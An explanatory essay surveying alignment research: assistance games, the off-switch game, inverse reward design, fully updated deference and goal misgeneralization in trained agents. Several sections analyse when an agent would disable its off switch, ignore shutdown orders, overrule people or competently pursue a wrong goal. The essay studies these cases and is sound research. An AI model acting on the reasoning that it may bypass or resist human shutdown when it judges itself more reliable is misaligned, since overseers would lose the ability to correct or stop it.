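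An agent that asks to reduce its uncertainty follows a different rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods that select questions by expected information gain, a measure of how much the answer would narrow the belief, because they may score a question highly even if the answer has no bearing on the task. The agent would learn exactly as much about the designer by asking for the goal in a training level as in the test level, but the answer would be no use in training, because the agent runs right there in any case.

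The threshold of 0.9 depends on the designer always answering truthfully. Suppose instead that the agent expects one answer in five to be wrong, and that its odds for the coin are 7.4 to 1, as they are after one run to the left. If the designer answered "right-hand end", the odds would fall by a factor of four, to about 1.8 to 1, and the agent would still run left. One answer can't change what the agent does, so asking one question has no benefit. Asking two would reduce the reward by 0.4, leaving at most 0.6, which is less than the 0.76 expected from running left at once. An agent that believes the designer is unreliable stops asking sooner, even if the designer is reliable.

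As before, the prior has to give both goals some weight, or the agent will never ask. The planner also has to look far enough ahead to include the decision that follows the answer. Otherwise it would count only the 0.2 penalty for asking.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the person object. Suppose the designer watches the agent and calls it back whenever it heads the wrong way, which lowers the reward by 0.3. With even odds that left is wrong, running left is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, so the agent should set off without asking. The agent also learns from being called back, because the designer would rarely do that if it were heading the right way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count this as information that acting provides. Their method, REVOIR, applies the same comparison to language models, and by its estimates a question often adds nothing when people can easily correct the assistant.

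A correction can also carry over to cases the person didn't touch. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an assistant that was helping someone build a house in Minecraft and made the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the intended height and removed the others.

All of this depends on π_H resembling the person. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot helping people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. The robot improved results for all four types of imperfect learner when it had the correct model of how they learned. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and occasionally chose another by mistake, the person could do worse than with no help.

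### Deferring to an off switch

In the coin game the agent pays for an answer and then follows it. Switching a machine off is a harder test, because the machine may be able to prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can tell the person what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

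Let U be the value of the proposed action to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is act when the average of U under its belief is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If it waits for the person, and she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is worth E[max(U, 0)].

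For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because the person allows the action when it would help and blocks it when it would do harm.

E[max(U, 0)] is never smaller than max(E[U], 0), and it is larger whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns whether U is positive from the person's decision, which it can observe only if it leaves the switch alone. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If U is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, waiting is worth about 1.40, compared with 1 for acting. With a standard deviation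 of 1, waiting is worth about 1.08.

This reasoning requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the switch went off at random, the value of waiting would lie between 0 and the value of acting, so the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing from waiting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for it only if the person never makes a mistake.

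Suppose the agent proposes to run left in the coin game's test level, and the designer can let it run or switch it off. People make mistakes, so suppose the designer makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the run would be good or bad. Waiting for the designer's decision is then worth p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε, where p is the probability that the coin is the goal.

| Probability that the coin is the goal | Run left without waiting | Switch itself off | Wait, if the designer never errs | Wait, if the designer errs 5% of the time |
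|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

If the designer never errs, waiting is always best. If the designer errs 5% of the time, the agent waits when its probability p of being right is 0.88, but bypasses the designer when p is 0.98. The expected payoff is p − ε for waiting, where ε is the designer's error rate, and 2p − 1 for bypassing the designer. So when p is above a half, the agent defers only if its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than the designer's.

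Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that bypassing the person is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a belief in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the robot's incentive to wait, Δ:

Δ = σ² × E[π_H′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π_H(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π_H′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with |μ| is what her interference would cost if it had nothing to do with U. The term with σ² is what the robot gains because her interference does depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern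 of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of these distributions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants, and varied how much uncertainty its designer gave it. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, because an underconfident robot that has to pick one proposal out of many often shows the person the wrong one.

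The result therefore requires that the robot's belief assign probability to both positive and negative values of U, and that the person make errors rarely compared with the robot. The off switch must also be the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself. Planning is easy in their game, which has one proposal and one decision, and they left games with many steps to later work.

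### Caution about a stated reward

An agent may also have to act in a situation its designer never considered, with nobody to ask or defer to. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this case by treating the reward function the designer wrote as evidence about the one she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably along dirt paths and not over grass. Her reward function does well on test maps with dirt and grass, but the robot then comes to a map with lava, which the function doesn't penalize.

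The method needs a likelihood, just as inverse reinforcement learning does. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the environment they are thinking about:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in the training environment of an agent that optimizes the stated reward)

β is the designer's reliability. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the true reward. To turn the likelihood into a probability, it has to add up the same expression for every reward function the designer might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One is to use a random sample of the reward functions she might have written. The other is to work out how an agent would behave in training under the stated reward, and then run inverse reinforcement learning as if the agent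 had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

Suppose the designer of the coin game writes a reward of +1 for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, optimizing this reward earns the full reward under either goal, so the written reward shifts the agent's odds between the goals no more than a demonstration in those levels would. The agent therefore gives no extra weight to the right-hand end, even though the designer's reward names it explicitly.

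A reward posterior alone doesn't make an agent cautious. Suppose its candidates for the value of a lava square are −10, 0 and +10, all equally likely. The average is 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava whenever that saves a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had computed, so they gave the robot a pessimistic planner, which samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward. In the example, this planner counts the lava as −10 and goes around it.

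Designers can define the worst case in several ways. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions taking it for each state or for a whole path, and comparing rewards with those of a chosen baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the baseline matters because it can shift the rewards of all options by a different amount under each candidate reward function. This doesn't change which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. For example, if the designer sets one of two actions to zero under every candidate, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless every candidate prefers the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using typical behaviour in training as the zero point and finding the worst case separately at each step.

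"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. One robot took the stated reward literally, and each of the others used inverse reward design with one of the two shortcuts. The paper measured the fraction of runs in which each robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot's features included an indicator for lava, but no training map could show what weight it should have. Another version had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a robot that trusted the wrong sensor would head for the lava. In both versions, the robots with inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot, and in the second they went to targets on which both sensors agreed.

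The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. Inverse reward design still kept the robot off the lava, because reward functions that penalize lava-like measurements fitted the training maps as well as the designer's function did. When the designer instead trained a classifier to sort squares into the three known terrains and based the reward on its output, every method did much worse, because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

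The experiment supports the idea on small maps with a simulated designer. Its planner had some advantage, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the version that performed best in a trial on the two simpler tasks before running the full comparison.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method requires the agent to know which reward functions the designer could have chosen and which planning or learning algorithm would turn them into behaviour. The agent also has to know the training environment, since it can't otherwise tell which situations the designer left out. The prior has to include a reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear reward functions, and they point out that if the robot saw terrain as raw colour values, probably no linear function would represent what the designer wanted.

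A pessimistic planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to doing better. In the coin game's test level, a worst-case planner with an even posterior values either direction at −1, so it stands still and gets a reward of 0 unless it can ask, in which case it gets 0.8.

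## When does a reward posterior fail to protect against a wrong goal?

An agent with a reward posterior asks and defers because it thinks it might be wrong about the goal. This protects people only if the agent remains unsure when it is wrong, but an agent that updates correctly on good evidence can still become sure of the wrong goal.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose the designer of the coin game wants the coin, but the programmer listed only places as candidate goals. The agent starts with even odds on two candidates, the right-hand end and the left-hand end. It watches the designer make ten runs in training levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and five in the test level, where the coin is on the left. The designer runs to the coin every time. As before, the agent assumes the designer runs the correct way with probability 0.88.

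| Evidence so far | If the list has only the two ends | If the list also has the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs right in training levels | Right-hand end favoured over left-hand end by 485 million to 1 | Coin and right-hand end tied |
| Five more runs, all left, in the test level | Right-hand end favoured over left-hand end by 22,000 to 1 | Coin favoured over right-hand end by 22,000 to 1 |

The same evidence makes one agent almost certain of the right goal and the other almost certain of a wrong one. The agent without the coin on its list runs right without asking, because its confidence is far above the 0.9 at which a question stops being worthwhile. It treats the five runs to the left as mistakes. Five mistakes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 40,000, which suggests that neither candidate is right, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. The agent could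 detect the poor fit from P(D), but samplers such as PolicyWalk never compute it. Telling the agent "the coin" wouldn't help either. The answer matches neither candidate, so an agent that allows for odd answers would treat it as noise and keep its odds.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated how missing reward features affect a robot's obedience. In each round, a person orders one of ten actions, sometimes by mistake, and the robot decides whether to obey. Her reward is a weighted sum of ten features of the action, and the robot estimates the weights from her orders. A robot with the right features earned more reward than one that obeyed every order, because it learned to overrule her mistakes. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still earned more than the one that always obeyed. A robot that lacked some of the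 features obeyed less than it should have, and it could earn less than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other order. If it would often have refused, it obeys from then on. This robot earned more than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as much when they weren't. The check works because a robot that acts on the single most likely reward function almost always obeys a first order if its list is adequate. Milli and colleagues did not know of a similarly simple check for a robot that plans with the whole posterior. The check would also miss the problem in the coin game, because each run has an explanation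 on the list even though the runs taken together do not. One run left is what a designer who wanted the left-hand end would do, and one run right is what a designer who wanted the right-hand end would do.

An agent can also be uncertain among candidate rewards that all share the same error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original name for assistance games. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of the minus, the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from every order, but the risky action looks better under both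 values, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. It also disobeys an order to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0.

Carey supposes that this error occurs with 10% probability. The disaster then happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Programmers could instead hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order. The person can then order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach the risky outcome by a route where nobody can shut it down, it will take that route. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an error-free prior and reward function.

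### When the person is not as the agent imagines

An agent that considers the true goal possible can still misread the evidence if its model of the person is wrong. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that any realistic model of human behaviour will contain errors, so it is crucial to know whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward.

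In the coin game, a reward posterior can fail to protect against the wrong goal even when the coin is on the agent's list. Suppose the designer has played so many training levels that she often runs right out of habit, but the agent doesn't know this and assumes that she runs the correct way 88% of the time. If she runs left in 55 of 100 test levels, the agent ends up favouring the coin by 485 million to 1. If she runs left in only 45, it favours the right-hand end by the same odds. A slightly stronger habit can therefore make the agent nearly certain of the wrong goal instead of the right one.

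Some errors in the model are less serious. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the most likely reward function behaves the same even if it is wrong about how often the person makes random mistakes. A robot that plans with the posterior average doesn't have this protection, because the assumed error rate determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. But the designer's habit isn't random, so changing the assumed error rate doesn't correct for it.

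An agent that is sure of a wrong belief about what a person wants can also explain away that person's protests. A commenter under the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines an agent convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Another comment suggests that agents should be uncertain about how people behave as well as about what they want. In the coin game, the agent might consider both a designer who wants the coin but habitually runs right and one who wants the right-hand end but is very clumsy. Either would explain 45 runs to the left, so the agent's odds between the two goals would stay near even and it would have a reason to ask.

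People's answers can mislead the agent too. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If she always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she prevents the 10% of bookings that she would dislike. If her answer is misleading with probability ε and the assistant has to follow it, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. When ε is above about 1.2%, the assistant should book without asking.

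This matches the earlier finding that the agent should overrule a designer who is more likely to be wrong than it is. Neth objects that the agent uses its own prior to judge how likely it is to be wrong. The off-switch game seemed to free designers from specifying the right reward function, but specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. A bad prior can make the agent confident enough to ignore people when it shouldn't. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studied similar choices in multi-agent games. If the agent thought the person would usually choose the worse payoff, it preferred not to ask for oversight, however uncertain it was.

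Caution can make the problem worse. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. The worst-case planner from "Inverse Reward Design" is an extreme example. If the designer's answers are always true, the planner asks in the coin game's test level, since asking guarantees 0.8. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the worst result of asking and following the answer is −1.2, while the worst result of standing still is 0. A planner that counts every possible outcome therefore stands still instead of asking.

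### Fully updated deference

Suppose that the agent has a reasonable prior and keeps learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that its uncertainty still won't make it let people correct it when that matters most. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference:

1. The agent's prior and its model of people are imperfect. Even after learning all it could from people, it would settle on a goal that differs from theirs.
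2. Once further evidence isn't worth its cost, the remaining uncertainty has no effect. The agent plans for the average reward function and has no reason to defer.
3. The agent expects to do better by staying on, learning what it can and then acting than by letting people take over.
4. The agent can foresee this. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off now, while it is still uncertain.

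Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the argument with an agent that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer lunges for the off switch, it rules out blue. Suppose the best outcome under the correct theory is worth 1 and any other product is worth 0. Guessing between the two remaining theories has an expected value of 0.5. If people would achieve 0.7 on their own after switching it off, the agent should allow the shutdown rather than guess. But if it can stay on and find out which theory is right before acting, it might get 0.95 after allowing for the delay. The argument for allowing the shutdown worked only because it left out this option. If people want neither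 paperclips nor staples, the plan the agent values at 0.95 gives them nothing they want, and the agent has no way of finding that out.

Convincing the agent that it can't learn any more by watching people wouldn't help. The agent was willing to let people take over because it believed that their choices reflected the right goal, and that belief also lets it learn the goal from their choices. Without that belief, it has no reason to hand over to them.

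Russell denies that learning would end in the wrong place. He argues that the agent can become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that if the prior excludes the exact true goal but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the value, they would probably still be much better off than if they relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. Neither offered a proof. Milli and colleagues' simulations support Russell a little, since extra features did no lasting harm. But designers can easily list enough features for a game that has only ten, and it is much harder to know what a sufficient list of human preferences would contain.

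Russell also denies that the agent can simply stay on and observe. Staying on is itself an action that might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell sees no problem if it is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, by the reasoning of the off-switch game, the agent should propose staying on and let people refuse. Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop deferring while still uncertain, as long as it expects that no further evidence will settle its remaining doubts. Russell's reply holds if, as in the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only way to learn whether staying on is good for her.

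*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows the same problem in an off-switch game that runs for 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 to the person each time and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it can ignore the order, do nothing harmful and propose the other action next. If it thinks that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on is worth 49.5 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. As a remedy, the post suggests letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down implies that nothing else the robot could do is worth doing. This depends on the robot trusting her judgement, and the post argues that people make more mistakes when they evaluate long plans.

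Other researchers accept much of Yudkowsky's reasoning but don't think the result is always bad. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to overrule people's mistakes, provided the robots' models are right. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent obeys requests to shut down, including that it knows the person's values and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. An agent that has learned everything can therefore still be obedient if what it learned is correct. The paper adds that CIRL agents often fail a more demanding test of human control. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether reduced obedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues think, or a flaw, as Carey thinks.

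According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky is right if the agent could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct, and Russell is right otherwise. This makes fully updated deference largely an extension of the objection about incomplete lists and wrong models of people. It adds that an agent may resist correction while it is still uncertain if it expects to become confident later.

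Several recent proposals therefore don't rely on uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) can change any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference gets weaker if the agent's uncertainty is badly calibrated or the person is irrational. It cites a proposal by Thornley for an agent that has no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still considers uncertainty necessary for deference, but it rejects the assumption that one precise utility function can describe what people want, and it gives shutdown commands strict priority over every other task.

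### When a network produces the posterior

A programmer can write out the candidate goals and the model of the person by hand for a small game, but neural networks would have to supply at least some of them in a system that works from images or text. According to Astral Codex Ten, uncertainty about the goal has no natural place in a system trained by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Russell replied that future systems might combine networks with parts that people program, as the game-playing program AlphaZero combines a trained network with a programmed search through possible moves. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems can pursue simple goals in artificial environments that their programmers fully understand, but he doubted that anyone knows how to direct one at real paperclips rather than at whatever makes a webcam show paperclips.

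Suppose the coin game's agent is a hybrid of this type. One network turns the screen into features, a posterior assigns probabilities to the possible rewards for each feature, and an ordinary planner chooses the actions. If the network has trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, it may learn a single feature for arriving there instead of separate features for the coin and the end, because one feature predicts the designer's runs just as well as two. The posterior then has only one candidate goal, so in the test level the agent is certain of it and runs right without asking. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal after training with correct feedback, and it happens despite the explicit reward posterior. "Inverse Reward Design" had a similar problem when a classifier trained on three types of terrain mistook lava for one of them.

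The part that interprets people can fail in the same way. Carey describes an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as a single action. Whenever the person chooses the good one, the agent correctly predicts that single action, so it passes Milli and colleagues' check perfectly. Once it is in charge, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown orders forever without any sign of a problem in its posterior.

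In large problems, networks may also have to do the updating, and AVRIL's overconfident posterior shows that they can do it badly. Neth points out that the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly. If the agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, in some situations it does better to refuse free information, and so loses a reason to defer.

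An agent with a learned posterior therefore shares a weakness with an end-to-end trained policy, since training determines whether either has any doubt in a new situation. But the hybrid agent has some advantages. If its posterior gives weight to both the coin and the right-hand end, its programmed planner will ask in the test level even if asking never earned reward in training, whereas an end-to-end trained policy would have had to learn to ask. If the posterior contains only the right-hand end, engineers can find this out by printing it in the test level. They can then add the coin, if the network has a feature for it or they can supply one.

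The advantages shrink as training takes over more of the system. If a network learns its own coordinates for the belief, as in VariBAD, engineers can't easily read the belief or add a missing goal. If the planner is also trained, it may not use the belief as a Bayesian planner would. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to maximize the person's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. A trained system might have an accurate belief about what its designer wants and still pursue a different goal.

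## Where is the goal in a policy trained end to end?

An engineer can print a hybrid agent's posterior over rewards, but a policy trained end to end has only its weights. To find out what kind of goal those weights could encode, and whether it could include uncertainty, we need to know how a reward changes them.

### How a reward changes the weights

Engineers usually train such a network with a policy-gradient method. Let w be the weights and τ a complete run through a level. The run has a probability P(τ; w) and a return G(τ), and training tries to raise the expected return:

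J(w) = Σ_τ P(τ; w) G(τ)

P(τ; w) multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actions by the probabilities of the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on w, so the slope of J is

∇J(w) = E[G(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)]

The agent plays a batch of runs. For each run, the method computes the small change in the weights that would make that run's actions more likely, and multiplies it by the run's return. It averages the results, changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats with a new batch. Actions from runs with high returns become more common.

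The reward enters this procedure only through G(τ). Suppose the coin game's agent cannot ask questions. Every training run that reaches the right-hand end also reaches the coin, so both candidate goals give the same return on every run and therefore the same gradient. If one engineer rewarded the coin and another rewarded the right-hand end, and both started from the same weights and random numbers, they would end up with identical networks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version of the method, limits the size of each change to the policy and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate returns. Both refinements depend on the goal only through the rewards the agent received, so the two engineers would still end up with identical networks.

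The network still has to act in the test level, and the reward does not determine how. For example, a tiny policy might have two adjustable weights. One multiplies a signal for the right-hand end that is always 1. The other multiplies a signal for the coin that is positive when the coin is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The sum of the two products is the log-odds of running right. Both weights start at 0, and each grows in proportion to the strength of its signal. The table shows the policy once it runs right 98% of the time in training.

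| Strength of the coin signal | Probability of running right in training levels | Probability of running right in the test level |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of the place signal | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Equal to the place signal | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Twice that of the place signal | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The training levels and the reward are the same in every row. Only the strength of the coin signal differs, because of the network's design. Even in the middle row, the policy has two learned habits that happen to cancel out, rather than two goals that it weighs against each other.

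Suppose the agent can also ask the designer what the goal is. In a training level, running right earns 1, asking first earns 0.8 and running left earns nothing. If the policy has a separate score for each action, a gradient step raises the scores of actions that earn more than the policy's current average and lowers the rest. Early in training, the agent still often runs left, so the average is below 0.8 and the score for asking rises. Once the average passes 0.8, each further step makes asking rarer. A Bayesian planner wouldn't ask in these levels either, but it would start asking in the test level. The network has only learned to ask less in levels like these. It also hasn't been trained to use the answer, since running right earns the most in training whether the designer says "the coin" or "the right-hand end".

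### The goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar define a trained agent's training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under that function. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

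This condition is weaker than equal returns. A reward function that also gave a small reward for every step to the right would make the same actions optimal in the coin game's training levels, so it would belong to the set. But it would give different returns, and so different gradients during training. The set depends only on the trained agent's behaviour, which many different training histories can produce.

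The set can also be very large, because the rewards of states the agent never visited can take any value. Krakovna and Kramar use this to study an agent that can shut down in a new situation. Suppose shutting down is best under some reward function in the set. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unvisited state gives another function in the set. If the agent can return to that other state repeatedly, and future rewards have enough weight, shutting down is no longer best. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9.

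This result assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training, and that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from the set. Such an agent pursues one goal with full confidence, however many goals the set contains.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result without any random draw. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every version of the environment used for training. One goal diverges substantially from another if, in some version of the environment, every policy that is optimal for the first is very bad for the second. Their lemma shows that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it, a training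 method that may output any agent that behaves optimally in training may output one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

The coin game illustrates the proof. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of every possible level is optimal for the intended goal in the training levels, because running there is also the best way to reach the coin. The training method may therefore output this agent, which runs away from the coin in the test level.

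Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" are then both optimal in training, but they lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, so perfect feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, then by a further theorem every fully capable agent will report what the engineer would say.

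The lemma shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is. It assumes that the method is indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could output any agent that is optimal in training. Real training methods have biases, as the tiny policy shows, and a bias could favour the intended goal, but the developers couldn't tell from the rewards whether it had.

The lemma also allows for a more careful agent, which runs right in training levels and asks in the test level. This agent is optimal in training too. The training method could output it, but nothing in training favors it over an agent that always runs right.

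### What agents did when the goals came apart

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers used PPO to train networks on arcade games that generate new levels automatically, and the networks received only the screen image as input. They count an agent as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there looks more like pursuit of some other reward function than like an unoptimized rule.

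In the CoinRun experiment, the agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training and in a random place in testing. In testing, the trained agents could still get through levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They did this consistently across training runs with different random seeds, so the goal was not picked at random from those that fit the training levels.

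An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so the size of the effect is hard to measure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that moved right or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may arise because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one test level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a baseline that treated the coin as invisible and found that the agents missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have weakly attracted them.

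Training levels in which the goals call for different behavior also give them different gradients, and a few such levels make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

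Equal returns in training make this failure possible, but agents can also fail without them. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, agents were rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. In further training runs, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. Agents still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful in testing, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

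Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up case study, cautions against relying on such counts alone. In its small mazes, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object before time runs out, though it takes 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. A capable agent may also step on one object on its way to the other. Researchers therefore need to measure how skilfully an agent moves as well as which object it reaches.

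### Inside a maze-solving network

In these experiments, researchers infer the goal from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for it inside one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which has 3.5 million weights. This network was trained on mazes where the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner.

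Mini and colleagues generated about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted its choices with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the choice even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. They conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, and that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it.

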